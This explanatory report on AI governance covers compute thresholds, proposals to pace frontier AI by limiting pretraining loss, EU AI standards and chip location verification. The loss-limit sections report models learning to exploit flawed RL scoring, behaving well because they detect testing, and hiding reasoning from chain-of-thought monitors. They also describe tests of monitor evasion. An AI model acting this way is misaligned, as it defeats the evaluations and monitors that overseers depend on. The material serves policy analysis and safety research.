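C / 6^t

A capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two years. The compute it needs would fall below the EU's threshold after about 15 months, even if no one tried to avoid the rule.

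DeepSeek-V3, for example, uses 37 billion of its parameters on each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula therefore gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a tenth of the figure for Llama 3.1 405B. The *Epoch Capabilities Index*, from the research institute Epoch AI, combines the results of many tests into a single score. Llama 3.1 405B scores about 128, and a version of DeepSeek-V3 released eight months later scores about 137. DeepSeek-V3 is more capable by this measure, even though it is well below the EU's threshold and Llama 3.1 405B is above it. Part of the difference in scores comes from improvements DeepSeek made after the main training run, which a regulator would also want to know about.

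By late 2026 the leading models were also under some of the thresholds. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Outsiders had generally guessed higher. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the disclosure, Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier indefinitely without any training run above 10^26 FLOP.

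The figure includes the later stages of training, as backslashN (2026) pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's largest models might still be above the threshold. If so, SB 53 would still apply to Anthropic as a company, but would require it to publish a report at release only for those models.

A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. The biggest companies keep building bigger computers, and smaller companies eventually reach a scale that was once exceptional. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimates that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP of training compute by the end of 2028. A regulator could avoid this by setting the threshold relative to the largest training run so far, but would then miss more of the smaller models that efficiency gains have made capable.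 Adjusting the number can't solve both problems, because the threshold uses one quantity to track both how capable a model is and how close it is to the frontier.

### Compute that developers spend after training

Training compute also doesn't measure how much computing a model does when people use it. Since late 2024, companies have sold reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. A model does about two operations per parameter for each token it writes. If Llama 3.1 405B wrote a 500-token answer, it would use about 4 × 10^14 FLOP. If it reasoned for 50,000 tokens first, it would use about a hundred times as much, with no change in its training compute. A model trained to reason in this way would often give a better answer after doing so.

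Developers use reinforcement learning (RL) to teach models to reason. The model attempts tasks, and the training program strengthens whatever earned a high score. RL comes after pretraining, the main run in which the model learns to predict text. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. It also finds that the change roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and RL, but the timing alone does not prove that they caused it.

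The change also makes it harder to judge how capable a model is when a threshold applies. A user can buy more reasoning per question, or run a thousand copies of an agent, years after the developer reported the model's training compute. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need so much of it for experiments, RL and generating training data. A limit on a company's total computing power would therefore restrict what the company can do, even where a limit on a single training run would not.

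### Thresholds as a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024) gave the best-known defence of these rules in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They accepted that training compute is an imperfect proxy for risk and argued that regulators should use it as an initial filter, not as the only basis for deciding which precautions a developer must take. Models above the threshold would undergo further assessment, such as tests and a risk assessment, and the results would determine which precautions were needed. Compute suits this purpose because it correlates with capability, developers can calculate it before training, and outsiders can check it. Heim and Koessler also expected regulators to update the thresholds and add other measures over time.

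If the filter selects a harmless model, the developer has to run some unnecessary tests. If it misses a dangerous model, nobody may examine that model, because the later stages cover only what the filter selects. A good first filter should therefore select too many models rather than too few, but a training-compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs now selects too few. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish has said that relying on that threshold kept an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, outside the rules, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

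Anthropic supported SB 53 with the 10^26 threshold as a starting point, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently. With progress at sixfold a year, the tenfold cut would make up for only about 15 months of it.

The defence is stronger for the EU's rule, because the Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 on other grounds, such as its test results or number of users, and a developer above the threshold can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk. SB 53 has no such route for models below its threshold, although California must review its definitions every year. Some dangerous models will always be below a compute threshold, so the rule needs a second way to cover them and someone with the authority and staff to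 use it.

### A proposal to measure prediction instead

In late 2026 the leading AI companies began to discuss pacing, or deliberately limiting the speed of frontier AI development. Their main concern was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors faster than people can check them. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. But to agree on a limit, companies would need something to measure, and training compute had become a poor choice.

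OpenAI's chief scientist suggested pretraining loss. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, describes modern AI as mostly a way of harnessing a simple process, training a program to predict a very large body of data. Loss measures how badly the program predicts text it has not seen. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the average of

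−ln(probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next)

A model that always gives the right token a probability of 1/2 has a loss of 0.69, and one that gives it 1/4 has a loss of 1.39. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so it carries the same information. The two models have perplexities of 2 and 4, as if they were choosing among two or four equally likely tokens.

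Pachocki published OpenAI's losses from GPT-3.5 onwards. GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's best released model, had a loss of 0.761, and an unreleased model from November 2026 had 0.732. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage of OpenAI's proposal for limits on training. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. He also expects models in that range to be harder to audit and more aware of when someone is testing them. Under the proposal, developers would therefore commit to "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross each one only after reaching a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of misbehaviour in a model's written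 reasoning.

The limit would matter soon, because the unreleased model's loss is 0.029 below Astra's, and another step of about that size would reach the top of Pachocki's range.

Loss has several advantages as a basis for such a limit. It sums up a wide range of abilities in one number. Ordinary tests stop being informative once models get nearly everything right, but loss keeps falling. It can also reveal progress in abilities that nobody has thought to test for, and developers can measure it before RL, the stage in which a model may pick up dangerous habits. Unlike training compute, it also reflects improvements in algorithms. Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

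### What loss leaves out

The first drawback is that loss does not reflect what a model learns through RL. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with the models' scores on Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was considerably more capable. Three Anthropic models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had the same loss of 0.279 but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5. Epoch AI's public index ranks the four OpenAI models in the same order, so the pattern does not depend on Anthropic's version of the test.

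*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart, so nearly all the company's progress in that period came from later stages of training. A limit just below GPT-4's loss would have done little to slow that progress. By contrast, METR found that OpenAI's loss had been falling about four to ten times faster since early 2026, according to 机器之心, while improvement in capability scores had not sped up nearly as much.

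In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov looked at open-weight reasoning models built on pretrained models with the same perplexity. Their capability scores still rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the result transfers so directly, and there is reason to expect a smaller effect, because the companies in the data were free to improve pretraining, whereas companies under a limit would put more effort into other ways of improving their models.

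Halving the speed would still help someone who wants more time for safety research a lot. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) treat the omission of RL as a reason to add other limits rather than reject this one. But they think it plausible that existing pretrained models are good enough for RL alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. In that case, a limit on loss might not prevent the outcome that worries the companies most.

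### How a company could make its loss look worse

Kaplan's second drawback is Goodhart's law. A company under the limit would want its loss to look high, and it could raise the figure without making the final product any worse. It could change how it lowers the learning rate near the end of pretraining, train the model partly for some goal other than predicting the next token, or let the format of the test data drift away from that of the training data. Customers do not choose products for their low loss, so a higher figure would do the company almost no harm. Lowering its score on a capability index, by contrast, would require the company to sell a worse product or lie, and an auditor has a better chance of catching a lie.

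Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a company that builds a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. The model would give every Z in the test text a probability of zero, and since −ln(0) is infinite, its loss would be infinite. That trick would be easy to notice, but to catch subtler ones, auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out abilities the company had hidden. Even then, it may be unclear what counts as cheating, because a company might have good technical reasons for switching to predicting several tokens at once.

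Comparing companies is difficult even if they are all honest. In the LessWrong post that quotes the proposal, David Manheim objects that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models each give a word a probability of 1/16, which is a loss of 2.77. If the first model treats the word as one token and the second splits it into two, the second averages a loss of only 1.39 per token. It looks much better although it predicted the word equally well. Anthropic's best released model has a loss of 0.237 and OpenAI's has 0.761, but each company used its own data and units, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable.

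A third party could solve this problem fairly simply by testing every model on the same private collection of text and dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens. Larsen and colleagues think a shared dataset would be easy to make. It would have to be large, though. OpenAI acknowledges that it had little unseen data to measure on, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out.

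### Where the effort would go

The third drawback Kaplan raises is that companies unable to improve pretraining could instead put a smaller pretrained model through much heavier RL, or even slip ordinary text prediction into the RL stage. Kaplan thinks this could be more dangerous. Anthropic trains its models on thousands of RL tasks, and if the scoring of one task has a flaw, heavy training can teach the model to exploit the flaw and to pursue high scores in general.

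As evidence, Kaplan published the results of automated tests for misaligned behaviour in four models, where a lower score is better. The models were built on pretrained models of increasing strength and had gone through similar training after pretraining.

| Model, from weakest to strongest pretraining | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
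| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

Kaplan calls this preliminary, and it has a serious problem. Fable 5.2 was also the model most likely to detect that it was being tested, and it may have behaved well for that reason. Four models from one company would be weak evidence in any case. They do not show what happens when a company applies much more RL to a small model, which is the situation a limit would create.

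Pachocki, by contrast, worries that as loss falls, models can do more without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less evidence for monitors that read it. Kaplan concedes that this is happening, and that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning when told to. He answers that the models used as monitors improve as well. Neither side has shown which effect is larger, and the case for limiting pretraining first depends heavily on the answer.

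*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that companies could also use the delay to develop better training methods. Larsen and colleagues call the result an overhang, a stock of unused discoveries. A thief could pass these discoveries to a competitor, and a company that left the agreement could catch up very quickly. Larsen and colleagues think the delay is probably worthwhile anyway, but would support the proposal much more strongly if it also restricted research on pretraining algorithms.

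### Using several measures together

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three other measurements:

- A capability score such as the Epoch index, taken after all the training is finished.
- Direct tests of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it.
- Estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research, and how much of the work still involves people.

Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, with access similar to an employee's, so they could test unreleased models. OpenAI and Anthropic have both committed to this. Kaplan also supports Amodei's suggestion that companies wait a set number of days before using a new frontier model for AI research. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) sums up Kaplan's view of OpenAI's plan as "the brake would not work". This is too strong, since Kaplan wants to mitigate the drawbacks of loss, not discard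 it.

Combining limits on several measurements is better than using any single limit, because a trick that changes one measurement often won't change the others. For example, a small model with heavy RL would have a high loss but also a high capability score. Loss can also be measured before RL begins, while a capability score can confirm that a model is too strong only after the company has built it.

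However, Kaplan's argument that capability scores are expensive to fake assumes that the company has to sell the model. The models most likely to speed up AI research are those that companies keep for their own use, and no customer would notice if a company showed evaluators a weakened version. The plan therefore depends on the embedded evaluators, who would need to confirm that the model they test is the one the company's researchers are using.

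Other proposals measure what companies do instead of what their models can do. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes auditing how companies divide their compute between improving capabilities and other work. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests making companies wait, perhaps nine months, after a model finishes training before they use it for AI research. A model's age is easier to establish than its danger, and a company can't gain by making the model score lower on a test. But a nine-month-old model may still be dangerous, and the AI Futures Project describes all its options as imperfect proxies for the goal of lowering risk.

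## Writing the rule into a technical standard

The EU's AI Act leaves standards bodies to work out much of its technical detail, including what counts as "appropriate" accuracy for a high-risk system under Article 15. The European Commission's official guide to the law, *AI Act*, lists CV-sorting software, exam scoring and credit scoring among the high-risk uses. A company that sells CV-sorting software therefore needs to know how accurate the software must be to comply.

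EU product law has worked this way since 1985. Legislators write the "essential requirements" for a product such as a toy, and engineers write standards that set out how to meet them. Such a standard becomes a "harmonised standard" once it has gone through the procedure described below.

### From "appropriate" to a test

The procedure begins with a request from the European Commission, the EU's executive. For the AI Act, the Commission sent its request to CEN, the European Committee for Standardisation, and CENELEC, its counterpart for electrical engineering. Both are private associations of national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN. The request covers subjects including data quality, human oversight, accuracy, cybersecurity and quality management.

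CEN and CENELEC gave the work to a joint committee called JTC 21. National bodies appoint experts to it, and the experts write drafts by consensus. To turn "appropriate accuracy" into something an engineer can check, they have to settle at least three things:

- **The measure.** If only 5 of every 100 applicants suit a job, a program that rejects everyone is right 95% of the time. A useful standard would make the company count wrongly rejected applicants separately.
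- **The test.** A program that sorts 92 of 100 test applications correctly could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 85% to 96%, at 95% confidence. If it sorts 1,840 of 2,000 correctly, the range narrows to about 91% to 93%.
- **The minimum.** The same standard may have to serve both CV-sorting and robot-assisted surgery, so a single figure would make little sense. The experts can instead tell each company how to choose a figure and justify it, but that gives the company a say in its own target.

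When a draft is ready, CEN and CENELEC hold a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment through a national body. The national bodies then vote. If they approve the text, the European Commission checks it against the law and its own request. The Commission described its checklist in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Under the checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, have reproducible tests, and set requirements for the product, not for the company's competence or resources.

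If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a product that follows the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers, which is known as a presumption of conformity. A regulator can still act against the product, but has to show that it does not meet those requirements. The standard is voluntary, so a company can prove compliance in another way, but it then has to persuade the regulator that its own reading of "appropriate" is right.

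Makers of most standalone high-risk systems, including CV-sorting software, assess their own compliance, so no outsider has to confirm before the sale that they applied the standard properly. Makers of biometric systems, such as face recognition, can assess their own compliance only if they have applied harmonised standards or an equivalent from the Commission. Otherwise, they must hire an outside assessor.

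### How late standards delayed the law

CEN and CENELEC missed both of the Commission's deadlines, as European Parliament Research's *AI Act* records.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests the standards by April 2025 |
| June 2025 | The Commission revises the request and moves the deadline to August 2025 |
| July 2026 | The EU postpones the duties for high-risk systems |
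| October 2026 | The Commission cites the first standard, on quality management |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties begin for standalone high-risk systems, such as CV-sorting software |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as lifts |

The Commission learned of problems with the drafts in February 2025, two months before the first deadline, when about a dozen officials reviewed them all. The officials found problems with the level of technical detail, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. These are hard to fix quickly, because changing the scope of one standard can leave a gap in another.

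The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties by 16 months for standalone systems and by 12 months for AI in regulated products. Its second recital lists the late standards among the reasons for the change.

The Commission first proposed that the duties start only after it confirmed that standards or other compliance aids were available, as Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains. Legislators chose fixed dates instead. Companies can plan around a fixed date, and further delays by the standards bodies can't move it. But if the accuracy standard isn't ready by December 2027, companies will have to meet the requirement for "appropriate" accuracy without a standard that defines it.

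The Omnibus also banned AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, gave countries until August 2027 to set up supervised test programmes for AI, and shortened the grace period for marking AI output. Other changes deal with overlap between the Act and product laws. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Act no longer applies directly to machinery, and that the Commission can add AI requirements to the machinery rules instead. For other products, such as medical devices and toys, the Commission can limit the Act where the product's own law has similar requirements.

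Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that Brussels only gained time. That is fair about the postponement, because a later date does not make any requirement clearer. Whether the delay was worthwhile depends on how soon the committee finishes the standards, because companies need months to apply a standard after it appears. In October 2026 all the other standards were still in development.

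### Standards for companies and standards for systems

CEN and CENELEC approved the first standard, EN 18286, in June 2026, and its citation took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). It supports Article 17 of the Act, which requires companies to have written procedures for designing and testing their systems, managing data and risks, and reporting serious incidents.

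EN 18286 is a process standard, which sets requirements for how an organisation operates. A performance standard would set requirements for the system itself, such as a score on a specified test. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced that EN 18286 "changes everything", but it changes less for someone who wants to know whether a system works. Although the Commission prefers requirements for products in its checklist, Article 17 is about the company, so a standard that supports it has to be too.

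Suppose an auditor certifies the maker of the CV-sorting software to EN 18286. The auditor has checked that the company has a procedure for testing accuracy, that staff followed it, and that somebody dealt with the results. Two companies could pass this audit even if one's software is right 75% of the time and the other's 95%. The certificate also creates no presumption about accuracy, because the standard covers Article 17, not Article 15.

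A performance certificate would show a buyer that one version of the software reached a certain score on certain data. It would give little evidence of how the software handles a different employer's applicants, and it could be out of date after the next update. A performance test before release would have missed the later rise in fabricated answers from the chatbot that Paul and Nandy audited. A process standard that required a new risk assessment after each rebuild of the chatbot's document collection could have caught the increase, but only if staff did the assessment properly.

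A buyer therefore needs both kinds of evidence, but the EU currently has a harmonised standard for only one. Until the other standards are available, the buyer can ask for the test results themselves, along with the version tested, the data used and the number of cases.

Many companies already advertise certificates for another process standard, ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023. The Commission considered using it for Article 17 but decided it was unsuitable, partly because ISO management standards define risk in relation to an organisation's own objectives, while the Act defines it by the probability and severity of harm. A company could carefully manage the risk that a biased CV-sorter will embarrass it while doing much less to protect applicants from being wrongly rejected. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may show that a company is well organised, but it does not create a presumption of conformity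 with the Act.

### Private committees and public choices

Other requirements in the Act are less technical than accuracy. Companies must reduce the risks of a high-risk system until the remaining risk is "acceptable", and they must look for biases that could harm people's fundamental rights. Experts who write standards on these subjects have to decide how much harm is tolerable, or let each company decide. They also face the conflict that Chouldechova proved between measures of fairness.

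Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius objected to this arrangement in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021). They argued that private standards bodies with little experience of fundamental rights would do the real rule-making, and that companies would then assess their own compliance. Groups that represent the public would struggle to take part in writing the standards, because the work is slow, technical and expensive.

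Outsiders also have trouble finding out who is writing the standards. CEN and CENELEC restrict working documents to participating organisations. Under their code of conduct, participants should not reveal who contributed information, except in the official minutes, unless that person consents. On the committee's online platform, even Commission officials can see only which national body appointed an expert. A consultant whose client is a large software company may appear there only as one country's delegate.

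Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained about this to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It argued that a few large companies dominate the work and asked the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes. The complaint relied on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice.

The first case, *James Elliott Construction* (2016), began with cracks in a Dublin youth centre, which the builder blamed on the crushed stone beneath it. The Irish Supreme Court asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret the harmonised standard for that stone. The Court of Justice said it could, because a harmonised standard forms part of EU law even though a private body wrote it. One of its reasons was that the Commission closely monitors the drafting and checks the result.

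In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profit organisations asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. The Court ruled against the Commission, finding an overriding public interest in disclosure because people must be able to read the law that applies to them.

The Commission has changed how it describes its role. In January 2025 the European Commission (2025) told the campaign group that it was "not responsible for the content" that CEN and CENELEC produce. Its later reply to the Ombudsman accepted responsibility for "detailed monitoring" and for checking each final text, but maintained that it may not interfere in the technical content as long as that content complies with the law. Under this position, no public official has to defend the choice of error rate, even though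 several different rates could count as "appropriate".

The Commission also reads the second judgment narrowly. In its view, a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Commission cites it, so that status gives the public no right to see drafts or minutes. This reading is plausible because the case concerned finished standards, but it means people get a right to read the rule only after the committee has made its choices. A national government or the European Parliament can still formally object to a cited standard, but the Commission decides whether to withdraw the standard.

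European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho opened an inquiry in September 2025. She found no maladministration, and credited the Commission with taking steps to keep standards bodies accountable and with reviewing the substance of their work. Even so, on 27 November 2026 she asked the Commission for more transparency in how these bodies develop AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Ombudsman cannot force the Commission to comply.

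### How well the usual defences hold up

Defenders of the system argue first that it needs experts who have built products such as CV-sorters and know how they fail. The Commission says it needs such people on the committee, so it rejects the conflict-of-interest rules that it applies to its own expert groups, which would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider. This is a good reason to let companies take part, but it doesn't justify hiding who they are, because requiring experts to name their employers and clients would exclude nobody.

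The Commission also points to consultation. In a committee survey launched in March 2025, independent experts and experts from civil society, public authorities and universities made up more than half of the total. This counts against the claim that industry dominates by numbers, but it doesn't show who writes the text or whom the "independent" experts advise.

Consumer groups, trade unions, environmental groups and small businesses each have an EU-funded organisation that takes part in drafting standards. The consumer organisation, ANEC, gets about €1.37 million a year and the trade unions' organisation gets €366,000, which must cover all their standards work, from toys to AI. ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, and the small-business organisation leads the working group responsible for it. These organisations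 influence the drafts, but the national bodies cast the final vote.

In Germany, the public had only two months to comment on the draft of EN 18286, from 20 February to 20 April 2026, and copies cost at least €149.80 (DIN, 2026). CEN and CENELEC approved the standard in June, which left about two months to deal with German objections.

The first AI standard took more than three years from request to citation, while legislators amended the AI Act itself in less than eight months, from the Commission's proposal in November 2025 to the final regulation in July 2026. So far, this record weakens another defence of standards, which is that they suit a technology that changes every few months because standards bodies can revise them without reopening the law. A revision should be quicker than a first edition, but nobody has yet had to revise a harmonised standard for the Act.

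Finally, if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver something inadequate, Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications", which also create a presumption of conformity. Public authorities would then be openly responsible for the choices. But when the Commission replied to the Ombudsman, both deadlines had passed and it still had no plans to use this power. It preferred to support the committee and perhaps issue guidance, which creates no presumption. The power would put more pressure on the committee if the Commission had a draft ready, but writing standards would take many more officials than the dozen needed to review them.

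### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots, with extra duties for those that pose "systemic risk". The EU presumes that a model poses this risk if the compute used to train it exceeds a threshold. These rules have applied since August 2025, but by October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested harmonised standards for them. Companies use a Code of Practice instead. Independent experts appointed by the Commission wrote it in less than a year, with comments from companies, academics and civil society, and the Commission published it in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it that year, and Meta declined.

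| | Harmonised standard | Common specification | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | Experts appointed by national standards bodies | The Commission | Independent experts appointed by the Commission |
| Presumption of conformity | Yes, once cited | Yes | No |
| Position in late 2026 | One, on quality management | None | In use since 2025 |

The Commission presents the Code as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards, but European Parliament Research points out that only harmonised standards can create a presumption of conformity for these models. A company that signs the Code can use it to show how it complies, and regulators know what to look for. They don't have to presume, however, that following the Code satisfies the Act. A company that doesn't sign must show that its own methods are adequate.

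Much of the Code is about process. Its eighth commitment requires companies to divide responsibility for systemic risk among four roles, which the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses in detail. Some people own a risk and must manage it, and others support and monitor them. An assurance function, such as internal audit, checks whether the arrangements work, and a senior body, such as a board committee, oversees them all. Companies must also give these people enough money, staff, information and computing power. The commitment addresses who inside a company is responsible when a model looks dangerous, which Reuel and colleagues left out of their map of technical governance.

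Under the Code, each company defines its own criteria for acceptable risk and has to justify them to the Commission's AI Office. The developer therefore makes the first decision, rather than a private committee. How strict the limit is then depends on whether the AI Office has enough staff to reject a weak one and is willing to do so. The Office at least knows which company proposed the limit, whereas an outsider cannot find out who proposed a clause in a CEN draft.

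## Building the rule into chips

An export ban, like a technical standard, works only if people apply it. Enforcing the US restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China is especially difficult because violators try hard to hide what they do. Location verification, meaning any method of checking where an exported chip is, would get some of the evidence of violations from the chip itself.

### How chips get to China

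US companies design most of the AI chips sold abroad, but factories in other countries make them, so American officials have few chances to intercept one. Several companies, such as a server maker, a distributor and a reseller, may then handle a chip before the customer gets it, and each sale is an opportunity to divert it. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), described the trade this way in an interview with Tavenner. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company in six months.

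The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls, looks for smuggling in trade and licensing data, intelligence reports, tips from industry and companies' own disclosures. It also checks some foreign customers in person. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the bureau's resources as extremely constrained. US authorities have also hidden tracking devices in some shipments, according to a Reuters investigation cited in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). But officials must suspect a shipment before they can hide a tracker in it, and the tracker is useless once somebody unpacks the chips.

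Nobody knows how many chips smugglers move. Prosecutors and journalists have exposed more than ten schemes, which together give a minimum, and researchers have built statistical models to estimate the rest. If investigators have found half of the smuggling, the true total is twice the known amount, but if they have found a tenth, it is ten times that amount. The estimate of 450,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025 is therefore very uncertain. Nobody disputes that the trade exists. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators in December 2026 that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

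### How a ping limits the distance

The leading technical proposal is ping-based location verification, in which a trusted server contacts the chip and times its answer:

1. A server in a known place sends the chip a long random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that it holds. Only the holder of the key can produce this digital signature, but anyone with a matching public key can check it.
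3. The chip sends the signature back, and the server stops the clock.
4. The server checks that the signature belongs to the right chip and calculates the greatest distance the signal could have covered.

The number is random so that the owner cannot record an answer in advance. The calculation relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light:

distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time / 2

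Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows at most 150 km between the server and the chip.

If a server in Singapore receives the answer after 6 milliseconds, the chip is within 6 × 150 = 900 km. Hainan, the large island at the southern end of China, is about 2,000 km away, so the chip is not in China. If the answer takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 4,500 km away, a range that includes Shenzhen and Shanghai.

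The slow answer does not show that the chip is in China, because a congested network could also delay an answer from the building next door. In this example, an answer within about 13 milliseconds (2,000 / 150) rules out Hainan and the mainland, but a slower one does not settle whether the chip is there.

The owner can delay an answer but cannot make it arrive sooner than light would allow. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, needs at least 17 milliseconds to answer a query from there. This limit is the method's main advantage over satellite positioning. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, notes that GPS can locate a device to within a few metres but that equipment costing about $200 can fake its signals. GPS reception is also unreliable inside data centres. Delay-based methods are accurate only to within 10 to 1,000 km, which is often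 enough to tell one country from another.

The server has to be closer to the chip than to the forbidden country, and preferably much closer. Hanoi is only about 140 km from the Chinese border, so a chip would have to answer a server there in less than 1 millisecond. The check is easier in much of Southeast Asia, which is farther from China.

Real signals are slower than the formula assumes, because light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum and cables take indirect routes. An inspector could allow for this by drawing a smaller circle, but a smuggler could exploit the allowance. Suppose ordinary traffic in the region covers 70 km per millisecond of round-trip time. The inspector might conclude from a 20-millisecond response that the chip is within 1,400 km, which would rule out Hainan. But a private fibre cable running straight to Hainan could cover 100 km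 per millisecond, so a chip 2,000 km away would respond in the same time. IAPS warns about such private lines. Using the speed of light in a vacuum gives a larger circle, but one that holds for any cable.

IAPS estimates that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The calculation needs only a few servers and a clock, but its result can't be trusted if the key is compromised.

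### What the key has to guarantee

A valid signature shows that whatever answered the server holds the chip's key. If a smuggler copies the key out of a chip in Shenzhen, an ordinary computer in Singapore can answer for that chip within a millisecond. The key therefore has to stay inside the chip, and every chip needs a different key, so that extracting one does not reveal the others. The chip's firmware, its built-in control software, must not let the owner use the key for other purposes. Somebody also has to keep an accurate list of which key belongs to which chip and who bought each chip.

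A smuggler who cannot copy the key gains nothing by using a computer in Singapore to forward the messages to Shenzhen, because forwarding adds delay. The measured delay also includes the time the chip takes to sign the number. If signing takes 5 milliseconds, it adds 750 km to the possible distance. The server can subtract those 5 milliseconds only if nobody can make the chip sign faster.

Smugglers can also simply disconnect a chip, which can then still train models on a local network but will not respond to the server. Legitimate chips also miss checks, for example during maintenance or because the owner keeps a data centre off the internet for security. Suppose a million exported chips are checked monthly, smugglers have taken 20,000 of them, and 3% of the others fail to respond in time. Investigators would get about 29,400 false alarms and at most 20,000 real ones. Many of the false alarms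 would come in clusters, because a fault often affects a whole data centre, and a phone call might resolve them. The bureau would still need a rule for deciding which missed checks to investigate, and enough staff to apply it.

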